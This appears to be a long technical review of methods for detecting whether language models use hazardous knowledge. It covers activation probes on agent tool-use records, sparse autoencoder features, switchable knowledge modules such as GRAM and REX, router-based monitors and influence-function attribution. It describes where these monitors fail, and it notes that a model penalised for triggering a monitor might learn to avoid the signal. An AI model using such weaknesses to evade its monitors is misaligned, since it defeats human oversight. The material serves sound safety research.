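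The original activations often had a larger advantage in cases where paraphrasing the question changed the label, meaning that the exact wording affected the answer the model gave without the hint. All the methods did worse on these cases, and the preference baseline's AUROC fell by as much as 0.275. Monitors using the original activations had the highest average for all four models. Some information about the model's behaviour is therefore specific to the original run, though the researchers do not know what it is.

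These results show that a monitor can predict with high accuracy whether a piece of information changed an answer, but the monitor may not have observed the change taking place. The original activations also helped monitors predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet seen, when there was no use of it to observe. The experiments were simpler than most conversations, since the models answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning. Researchers can also learn whether a hint changed an answer by deleting it from the prompt, whereas deleting knowledge from a model's weights is much harder.

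### Risk that no single message shows

Stronger evidence for reading activations comes from AI agents, language models that act through tools such as databases and payment systems. An agent can safely issue a payment if the user asked for one, but not if the user asked only for a review of the invoice. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied cases like this, in which every message looks harmless and whether the action is safe depends on what came before it.

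One test used pairs of tool-use records selected to have identical messages and final actions, character for character. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe record. The test measured how often a method gave the unsafe record the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

On pairs of tool-use records, three safety classifiers did no better than guessing, and some did worse. The same classifiers were right more than 70% of the time on pairs in which one record contained openly harmful content. But a simple direction in the classifiers' own activations ordered the tool-use pairs correctly up to 94% of the time, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the end of the network, where the classifiers produce their verdicts.

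Jiao and Anderson tested whether the direction merely detects missing text by making the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called. The scores fell to near chance, so the activations must carry information about the relation between the edited description and the action. Nearly all the detectors in Sadhu and colleagues' study failed to pick up this kind of relation.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. A model calling a tool has to look up that tool's description anyway, so an incomplete description is likely to affect its activations. The crossed compliance cases require the model to compare a number with a limit and then apply a rule that may favour either result. A model reading the text once may never make that comparison. Activations probably reveal a relation better when the model has already computed it.

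Jiao and Anderson also found that the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost at right angles. To check this, they estimated each direction twice, using separate halves of the data. In the two general-purpose models, the estimates for the same risk agreed closely, with similarities as high as 0.81 and 0.87 (1 means identical). The similarity between the two risks stayed near zero. A probe trained on dangerous requests could therefore miss dangerous actions.

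They built a monitor from these readings and tested it on six collections of agent records, scoring it by macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7 when trained on examples from all six, against 62.3 for the best existing classifier. When each collection was held out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and the best existing classifier 61.1. On TraceSafe, the collection that supplied the matched pairs, holding it out lowered the probe's score from 77.5 to 41.7. The activations contained the information, but a probe trained on other kinds of risk did not detect it.

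None of this shows that the models used the information. The classifiers provide evidence that they did not, because their verdicts failed to distinguish the unsafe records even though their activations did.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe summarises the activations in a single score, which can mix a subject with other things that happen to accompany it. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations, h, as a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

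a = f(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂a + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers, f is a function that sets most entries to zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. One common form of training minimises

loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ·Σ|aᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each entry aᵢ is the strength of one feature, which might respond to a concept such as disease transmission. Researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each feature based on texts that activate it.

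*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used such features to unlearn hazardous biology. The method compared which features were active on abstracts about expert-level virology and on abstracts about general biology. It first picked the features with the largest difference in the number of tokens on which they were active, then kept those whose total activity was also much higher on virology. For example, a feature might be active on 900 virology tokens and 100 biology tokens, with total activity of 2,700 and 90. The difference in tokens is 800 and the ratio of total activity is 30, so the feature would be a strong candidate. A feature that responds to punctuation would be active about equally often in both sets, so the method would reject it.

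Most of the selected features had labels related to viruses, the spread of disease or biological threats, but two in Gemma-2-2B had labels that referred to flowers and financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues looked at more examples and found that the flower feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the financial one on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Either the autoencoder had merged separate concepts into one feature or the labels described only part of what the features respond to. Either way, an auditor who relied on the labels would have discarded two features that are active on hazardous text, while a monitor that included them might flag a harmless article about flowers.

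The selection method compares virology with the rest of biology, so it selects features that respond to virology, whether or not the text is dangerous. A harmless lecture on how viruses copy themselves could activate many of them.

*CRISP* goes further than most feature studies by changing the model. The researchers fine-tuned it to make the selected features less active on virology text while keeping its activations on general biology close to their original values. Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while its score on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. This suggests that the features are related to the model's ability to answer the WMDP questions. But the fine-tuning also changed weights across several layers and discouraged activity in all features on virology text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the selected features. Ashuach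 and colleagues also acknowledge that the knowledge may remain in the weights in some other form.

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a small project that one researcher completed over a weekend, had a less favourable result. It looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that differed between harmless and hazard-related biology prompts, and grouped them into categories such as hazard and refusal. On inspection, many of the top features represented general technical vocabulary or the language of governance. A prompt about a dangerous experiment often mentions regulations and committees, so a statistical comparison can easily select features for those words.

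The refusal features were not specific to hazards either. They were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts, even though the model went on to help. DeLeeuw suggests that they may detect biology in general. The model refused 67 of 100 hazard-related prompts, and the hazard features stayed active during 39 of those refusals. As with the word "phishing" in Yang and colleagues' study, the continued activity could reflect either a superficial refusal or recognition of the hazard.

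DeLeeuw combined the features into a score for how far a model's internal activity differed from its reply. The score was higher for hazard-related biology than for harmless biology on the prompts used to calibrate it. When DeLeeuw recalibrated it on differently worded prompts, harmless biology scored higher. The project is too small to settle how well features work in general, but one would expect this reversal if the score depended on how the prompts were phrased.

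### Features in protein-design models

The same problem arises in models that don't process language. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts their shapes. They looked for features that distinguish toxins and other proteins involved in disease from harmless ones. At the layer of RFdiffusion3 that worked best, the autoencoder turned 768 activations into 12,288 features, of which about 80 were active at a time.

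For proteins, the family corresponds to the subject. Proteins that share an ancestor tend to have similar shapes, so a probe could learn to recognise a family of snake toxins without learning anything about toxicity. Yu and Olson tested for this by comparing random splits of their data with splits in which no training protein was closely related to a test protein. In an early layer of RFdiffusion3, the AUROC of a probe on the ordinary activations fell from 0.72 to 0.59 under the stricter split. At the best layer, a probe using the features fell only from 0.877 to 0.817, and the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.819. Some features were active at only a few positions in a protein, such as one section of a viper toxin.

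These features seem to capture more than family resemblance, but the evidence is thin. There were only 275 examples, and the AUROC under the stricter test ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 depending on which fifth of the data the researchers held out. The hazardous set also included viral proteins, while the researchers excluded proteins with virus-related keywords from the harmless set. A feature that responded to viral proteins in general would therefore have looked like a hazard feature.

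Yu and Olson also ran a causal test, in which they computed the average difference between the model's activations for hazardous and harmless proteins. They added this difference to the activations at several strengths while the model redesigned ten hazardous proteins. A separate classifier gave the resulting designs the same hazard scores at every strength. The test may have failed for technical reasons, such as too few design steps for the change to take effect. They have shown that hazardous and harmless proteins can be told apart from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this difference when it designs a protein.

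### Controls for a claim of use

To show that a monitor detects the use of hazardous knowledge, a researcher first has to compare hazardous texts with harmless ones on the same subject. The two groups should match in vocabulary, length and style, since a monitor could use any of these to tell them apart. For example, if a virology probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 when the harmless texts were ordinary conversations to 0.72 when they were closely matched virology questions, most of its original performance would have come from detecting the subject. It also helps to ask the same hazardous question with and without a document that contains the answer. The subject and the hazard stay the same, but the document reduces the model's need for stored knowledge, so a monitor of stored knowledge should give a lower score when the document is present.

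The researcher would next make the comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge, ideally one trained on filtered data. A model that has undergone RMU is a poor substitute because it may still hold the knowledge despite the added noise. The filtered model's activations will be arranged differently, so the researcher would train a new probe of the same kind on it and test that probe on the same matched texts. If the new probe had an AUROC of 0.70 in the invented example, very little of the original probe's 0.72 could depend on the model having the knowledge. A much lower AUROC would be more promising, but it wouldn't prove that the original probe detects use, because a model that knows less virology may also be worse at recognising a hazard.

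Only an intervention can show whether a monitor detects the use of hazardous knowledge or just recognises the subject. The researcher suppresses the knowledge inside the model, or the activity that the monitor detects, and checks whether the answers change. Suppressing random directions of the same size shows how much of the change comes from general damage to the model, and testing harmless virology questions shows whether the effect is specific to the hazardous knowledge. The monitor's scores should then predict which answers change. If suppressing the knowledge alters low-scoring answers as often as high-scoring ones, the monitor is not measuring reliance, however well it identifies virology.

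## Measuring reliance by switching knowledge off

Filtered and unlearned models are imperfect comparisons for measuring reliance, so several research groups have tried to build a switch into the model. They train the model so that one domain's knowledge collects in a module, then compare its behaviour with the module on and off.

### A formula for reliance

Suppose the model has already written an answer. Let x(t) be the token at position t, and x(<t) all the text before it, including the prompt. The token's reliance on the module is

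r(t) = log p_on(x(t) | x(<t)) − log p_off(x(t) | x(<t))

Here p_on is the probability that the full model gives the token, and p_off is the same probability with the module off. A positive value means the module made the token more likely. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means it made the token about twice as likely. To get p_off, the operator runs the same answer through the model with the module off and records the new probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a second answer.

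In an invented example, a chatbot explains that soap mostly rinses norovirus away "because norovirus has no lipid envelope".

| Token | Probability, module on | Probability, module off | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| norovirus | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| has | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| no | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| lipid | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| envelope | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The values add up to 3.40, so the phrase is about 30 times as likely with the module on as with it off (e^3.40 ≈ 30). Two technical words account for nearly all of the total. In a 100-token answer with no other reliance, the average would be only 0.034 per token, so averaging can hide a short stretch of reliance, just as it hides a short request from a probe.

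If the student had pasted in lecture notes containing the explanation, the model could copy "lipid" from them even with the module off. The probability of "lipid" might then be 0.95 with the module on and 0.94 with it off, a reliance of only 0.01.

The measure depends on exact wording. With the module off, the model might write "fatty" instead of "lipid", and the formula would count that difference even though the meaning is the same. The measure also takes the earlier text as given, so once an answer has stated the decisive fact, the model may easily predict the remaining steps without the module. Those steps then look independent of the knowledge, even though the model needed it to reach them. A monitor that looks for unusual vocabulary will also miss a decision expressed in one ordinary word, such as a chatbot's bare "no" to a technical question.

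r(t) measures reliance on a module, which equals reliance on hazardous knowledge only if the module holds all of that knowledge and nothing else. If the rest of the network also stores the fact that norovirus has no envelope, r(t) will be close to zero even when the model uses that fact. If the network depends on the module for ordinary grammar, r(t) will be high on every subject. How well the measure works therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

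### Steering what a model learns into one place

In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts each weight to improve the prediction, using the gradient, the slope of the prediction error with respect to that weight. Every weight may change a little, so knowledge about viruses can end up anywhere in the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets a part of the network learn from the text, and a value of 0 prevents it. The masks affect only learning, so the whole network can still contribute to the prediction.

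The researchers tested the method on a model with 28 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. They aimed to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the learning from selected tokens in those stories to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. Very brief training on other stories then repaired the damage caused by the deletion. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, the method removed the topic better than every other method tested, including data filtering.

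Filtering does badly in that situation because the model still learns about forests from the unlabelled stories, which stay in the training data. Gradient routing benefits from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once training on labelled examples has placed some knowledge in one part of the model, related knowledge gathers there too. In another experiment, they directed learning about one token, "California", to a single activation in the middle layers of a larger model. After training, that activation was also closely associated with tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", even though they had never directed learning about those tokens there.

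Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method in December 2025 as selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few weights in every layer for the hazardous domain and applies these rules:

| Label on the training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | On | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | Off | All other weights |
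| No label | On | All weights |

The second rule makes the rest of the network practise working alone. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At any given level of general knowledge, the model without its reserved weights predicted biology articles less well than models trained on filtered data. This held even when the filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Many articles outside biology contain some biology, and a filter that drops whole documents can't remove only that part.

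They then retrained the models on biology until each matched a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed about 92 million tokens of biology text, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. By this test, a model with its reserved weights off comes close to one that never learned the subject, which is the comparison needed for the reliance formula.

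### GRAM

SGTM divides a model's knowledge into two parts. *GRAM* (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced in July 2026, gives each of several domains its own module. The modules sit beside the MLP, the fact-storing block of each layer. The output of a GRAM layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ·Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the main block, called the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With four modules, an operator who wants to enable only the first would set m to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

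Training uses two kinds of batches. On an auxiliary batch, such as a set of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every such batch, while the rest of the network learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). On a core batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works with modules on or off.

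To compare models, Roland and colleagues convert prediction error into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record how its error on each subject falls over time, and fit a curve:

L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here L is the error after s training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the ordinary model would need to reach any given error. The compute ratio is the number of steps needed to reach the tested model's error, divided by the number needed to reach the fully trained ordinary model's error. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, its compute ratio is 0.6. A lower ratio is better for knowledge the developer wants to remove.

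A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the virology knowledge remains. Prediction error falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in compute. If the error fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), a ratio of 0.6 would mean an error only about 5% higher. Also, much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core can predict without knowing any virology.

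In a small test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
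| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on every measure, but a little fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt. The same pattern held in a more realistic experiment on 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Specialist texts made up only 1% of the training data.

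Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both GRAM and filtering removed knowledge more effectively, and the models still performed about as well as an ordinary model on the knowledge they kept. This is encouraging for larger models, but the two largest sizes had only one training run each. A change in the training procedure also made GRAM's result on the virology knowledge it kept unusually high at 5 billion parameters.

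GRAM's advantage over data filtering was clearest when half the training data had no labels. With all modules off, a 400-million-parameter GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The unlabelled batches trained the core and every module together, so absorption probably moved much of the specialist knowledge into the modules. Roland and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and they had to make the modules much smaller to get these results.

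### Which words depend on a module

Prediction error is the average of −log p over a text's tokens, so the average reliance over the text equals the increase in error when the module is switched off. A compute ratio therefore summarises reliance across a whole collection of text. To examine individual words, Roland and colleagues took one short technical sentence from each of three domains and measured how much worse each model predicted every token than an ordinary model trained on all the data.

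One sentence described how the herpes simplex virus stays dormant. With the virology module off, the error rose mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammatical words. Switching the module on brought the error on the affected words almost back to normal. In the nuclear physics sentence, the affected words included "fission" and "scission". These increases were measured against a separate, ordinary model rather than the same model with its module on, so they are not exactly r(t). But the two measures should nearly agree, because the errors with the module on were very close to the ordinary model's.

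Roland and colleagues chose these three sentences as illustrations. MaxEnt produced the same pattern in them, even though fine-tuning recovers most of the knowledge it hides. A sharp loss of probability on technical words therefore can't show that the comparison model lacks the knowledge. Showing that requires other evidence, such as slow relearning.

With SGTM, by contrast, Shilov and colleagues found that the error rose moderately on many tokens, rather than enormously on a few, across a whole test set of biology articles. The results may differ because the GRAM examples were selected sentences, or because the two methods remove knowledge differently. A monitor that responds only to sharp peaks in r(t) would suit the GRAM examples but could miss reliance spread thinly over a paragraph.

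A module can also run at partial strength. Roland and colleagues replaced the switch with a weight t between 0 and 1:

h_out = core(h_in) + t·module(h_in)

As t rose from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's own subject climbed steadily to about 1, while the ratio on general text stayed at about 1. An operator could therefore grant partial access by setting t between 0 and 1. Varying t could also help check a reliance measurement. If a technical word becomes steadily more likely as t rises and general text doesn't change, the module is probably supplying something specific, whereas an abrupt change at one setting might only mean that an unfamiliar configuration has disrupted the model.

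The result for general text depends on how often modules run during core batches. In the story experiment, when no module ran during these batches, the core's compute ratio was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. When one module always ran, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off. For a model trained this second way, the formula would show reliance on the virology module even in a conversation about cathedrals.

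### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM and SGTM have to shape a model from the start of its training. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which Jin, Ma and colleagues describe in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), starts from a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three open models they used, has 256 experts in each layer, and the router picks eight.

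REX measures how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text, then subtracts the second frequency from the first. An expert that the router picks for 30% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones has a difference of 25 points. An expert with frequencies of 60% and 58% has a difference of only 2 points, because the router also picks it often for general text. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals.

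Training then separates the copies from the original experts. Hazardous text updates only the new experts. General text updates only the old ones, with the new ones hidden so that the model learns to work without them. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Finally, Jin and colleagues remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains. The table shows the effect on Qwen3.5.

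| Version of the model | WMDP biology (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts removed, before RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts removed, after RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| New experts put back, after RMU | 80.8 | 80.1 |

The last two versions share every weight except those of the new experts, so the 48.4-point difference between them is a direct measure of reliance. Jin and colleagues also checked whether removing other experts would have the same effect. On another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts before the RMU step lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

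But some of the knowledge lies outside the new experts. Before RMU, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% with those experts removed, and RMU may have hidden the remaining knowledge instead of erasing it. On Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score by 15.1 points before RMU and by 32.3 points afterwards. Measured reliance on a module can therefore double because the developer has suppressed the same knowledge elsewhere in the model.

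The biology experts also contain harmless biology knowledge. Biology and health made up 15% of the general-knowledge questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline in performance on them after the biology experts were removed. GRAM's virology module likewise learns from virology papers in general. High reliance on the experts or the module shows that an answer needed specialist biology, but a monitor would still have to judge whether that biology was dangerous.

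Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions. A Qwen3.5 model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the biology questions. For REX, they put the new experts back during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, and the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. When they fine-tuned without the new experts, it rose to 63.0%. The 63.0% figure is a better guide to what may happen after release, because people who download the public model don't have the experts to put back.

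### Reading the router during use

Calculating r(t) requires a second pass through the text. A mixture-of-experts model already computes which experts to use for each token, so a monitor could record this routing with almost no extra computation. After REX, the new biology experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17% to 27% before training. The cyber experts received 35% to 47%. The share was much lower on general text, though it reached 20% in one model. Jin and colleagues measured these shares to check the relocation and did not test them as a monitor.

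Routing can show that a module was used, but not that it changed the answer. REX trains its router to distinguish the two kinds of text, so heavy use of the new experts could mean only that the router has detected the subject. For example, a model correcting the punctuation of a virology paper might send every token to the virology experts and still make the same corrections without them.

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, tried monitoring ordinary mixture-of-experts models, whose experts specialise without any direction from the developer. RouteScan never reads the prompt or the activations. It counts the processing threads that the graphics chips assign to each expert while the model reads the prompt, which closely track how many tokens each expert receives. Dividing each expert's load by the layer's total gives a share pᵢ. RouteScan also calculates an effective number of experts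 for each layer:

effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ

If four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6. The effective number is below four because one expert has most of the total share. A linear classifier uses these figures and the individual shares to score the request.

On four open models, RouteScan had an AUROC above 0.91 for kinds of harmful request that were missing from its training data, and above 0.95 for familiar requests in new jailbreak formats. An outside auditor could use it without seeing what users wrote, but could still infer some general attributes of the text from the counts.

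These scores measure how well RouteScan recognises harmful prompts. It finishes before the model writes anything, so it cannot show whether the model used hazardous knowledge in its answer, refused or didn't know the answer. In a preliminary test, Lv and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that had the same structure but different key phrases. The expert loads separated the two groups fairly well, but that could reflect the phrases themselves. Experts in ordinary models often specialise in superficial features such as syntax, so heavy use of an expert is weak evidence of which knowledge the model is using.

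### Watching for dangerous combinations

*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, November 2026) proposes combining this kind of monitoring with deliberate specialisation. Watts and Sokol think written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing, and want a signal that would be hard for a model to hide without losing some of its ability. They have not built or tested their design.

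In the design, text first passes through a general "commander", a large part of the network that plans and chooses where to send each token. A router then sends the token to a general module or to specialists in subjects such as virology and cyber attacks. A final "interpreter" turns their output into the model's answer. Within the commander, certain experts would specialise in deception, evading detection, modelling other people's beliefs and long-term planning. Developers would create these specialists by labelling training data according to the abilities it involves and using methods such as gradient routing.

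A monitor would check whether dangerous-domain modules and strategic-planning experts are unusually active during the same task. A student asking about norovirus might activate the virology module, and a chess player might activate the planning experts. Heavy use of both would trigger a response, such as disabling the module, requiring permission before the model uses a tool, or stopping the task. Watts and Sokol expect this combination to be rare in harmless work. That seems doubtful in cybersecurity, where a company may hire people to plan a stealthy attack on its own systems. A pandemic-preparedness exercise could cause similar false alarms in biology.

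They suggest five experiments, some of which they may run themselves on a small model.

| Question | Test | Result that would support the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Does module activity reveal that a model is using an ability when it writes no reasoning? | Train a small modular model on artificial tasks and compare the signal with a monitor that sees only outputs | Clearly better recall, with a tolerable number of false positives |
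| Is the ability in the module? | Remove the module and repeat the benchmarks | The specialist skill gets worse and other skills survive |
| How much general ability does the design cost? | Compare it with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of similar cost | A small gap, ideally under 10% |
| Does the separation survive training that penalises use of the module? | Fine-tune with a penalty on routing to the labelled expert | The skill gets worse instead of moving elsewhere |
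| Can developers convert an existing model cheaply? | Add a trained expert to a small open model and repeat the other tests | The earlier results still hold |

Watts and Sokol expect the first two tests to succeed in at least some set-ups, and expect a converted model to do worse than one built with modules from the start. They say the whole idea might not deserve further work if module activity was uninformative and removing modules had no effect, even in the most strictly separated versions. To show that module activity tracks reliance, researchers would have to combine the first two tests and check whether the activity predicts which answers change when the module is switched off.

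### Objections and replies

Watts and Sokol acknowledge that knowledge may leak into shared parts of the network, where a model could use it without activating the module. They argue that training can limit leakage, and that a model will tend to use the specialist module anyway because it works better. Shilov and colleagues provide some evidence for the first point. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the reserved weights off, the largest model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

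A developer also has a reason to allow some leakage. In GRAM's story experiment, letting the core learn from every auxiliary batch instead of none raised its compute ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With REX, much of the knowledge stayed outside the new experts until RMU suppressed it. A low module signal is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using hazardous knowledge, unless the developer has measured what the model can do with the module off.

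A model might also build a dangerous ability from harmless parts, such as general chemistry and planning, without activating any dangerous-domain module. Watts and Sokol take this seriously, especially if a developer relied on their design to remove abilities. For monitoring, they think it would be much harder for a model trained this way to become highly skilled at virology without the virology module than with it, but they offer no measurements. If a model did become skilled without the module, r(t) would correctly be close to zero because the answer would not depend on the module, but the answer could still be dangerous.

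Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, could push abilities out of their modules. Watts and Sokol would keep the gradient masks in place and test for leakage during this stage. They also warn developers never to penalise a model for setting off the monitor, since that could teach it to avoid the signal. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, uses a monitor's flags to decide where in the network a model learns a behaviour, not whether the behaviour is rewarded. They report that their models did not learn to get around the monitor, and that removing the designated part of the network also removed unintended behaviours in cases the monitor would have missed.

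GRAFT deals with unintended behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know whether reinforcement learning or instruction training would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. REX withstood fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was ordinary training on examples. Watts and Sokol's fourth proposed experiment would test the worst case directly by rewarding a model for avoiding its own module.

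The extra resources these methods need seem moderate so far. SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. GRAM used no more training compute than an ordinary model, and to offer five combinations of knowledge it needed a fifth of the compute of training five filtered models. It does need extra memory, since the main experiment used four modules, each a tenth of the size of the ordinary MLP. Roland and colleagues warn that adding GRAM to a commercial training system would take significant effort. Watts and Sokol hope that routing each token to only a few modules would offset the extra resources their design needs, but a developer would first have to label large amounts of training data and change how it builds models. REX avoids training from scratch but separates knowledge less completely.

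GRAM could not supply the signal that Watts and Sokol want because it has no learned router. Its core runs on every token, and if an operator enables the virology module for a trusted laboratory, that module does too, even in an email about parking, so a monitor has no routing choices to record. Watts and Sokol would add a router that chooses modules for each token. With the current GRAM, an operator can still calculate r(t) by running an answer through the model again with the module off. This takes less time than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once, but doing it for every conversation would add noticeably to computing costs. A provider could limit it to conversations already flagged by a probe that takes little compute, and use the result to separate answers that needed the module from those that only mentioned its subject.

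## Tracing an answer to its training documents

Switching off a module can show that an answer depended on specialist virology, but not where the model learned it. A developer who finds a dangerous answer in its logs may want to find the training documents responsible, so that it can leave them out of the next model's training data or fix the filter that missed them. Data attribution means finding the documents whose absence from training would have made the answer less likely. It uses the same kind of counterfactual as reliance, but removes a document instead of a piece of knowledge.

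One way to test whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Testing billions of documents this way would take billions of training runs, and the results could still mislead. If fifty webpages state that norovirus has no fatty envelope, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, even though the model learned the fact from them. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, which describes an open-source attribution library, that dividing the credit exactly would require testing every combination of documents, which takes 2^N training runs for N documents, or more than a million for twenty. Practical methods instead estimate the effect of removing each document alone and assume that the effects add up, which is a poor assumption when documents repeat the same fact, as the fifty webpages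 do.

### The influence function

The influence function avoids retraining by estimating what would happen if training gave one document slightly more weight. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*:

dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(θ*, zₘ)

Here zₘ is the document, wₘ is how heavily it counts in training, and φ is a number that measures the output, such as the log probability of the answer. The model's trained weights are θ*, and ℓ(θ*, zₘ) is the model's prediction error, or loss, on the document. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight in the model. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how the slopes of the total training loss change as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised ᵀ means the last step multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products.

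The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Training on the document pushes the weights in the direction −∇ℓ. Multiplying by H⁻¹ adjusts that push for how strongly the rest of the training data resists it, and ∇φ converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the answer's log probability. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with ∇φ = (1, 1) and a diagonal Hessian H with entries 1 and 8. Document A has a gradient of (−2, 0) and document B has (0, −4). A's influence is 2, while B's is 4/8 = 0.5. Without the Hessian, B would look twice as influential as A because its gradient is twice as large. The Hessian reduces B's influence because the other training data constrain the second weight more tightly than the first.

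For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The formula also needs a gradient for every training document, each with one entry per weight. And it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a large model well before that.

EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller tables. Other methods compress the gradients or leave out the Hessian altogether. MAGIC traces each example's effect back through the whole training run. To test the accuracy of these methods, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, and retrained it 400 times on different parts of the data. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and real effects on 50 test items,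 where 1 would be a perfect score.

| Method | Approach | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Works back through a few long segments of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses one saved model and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Does the same with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The most accurate method requires a record of the training run. If an open model is released only as finished weights, investigators can apply this method only to fine-tuning they do themselves. The methods that scale best to large training sets are the least accurate.

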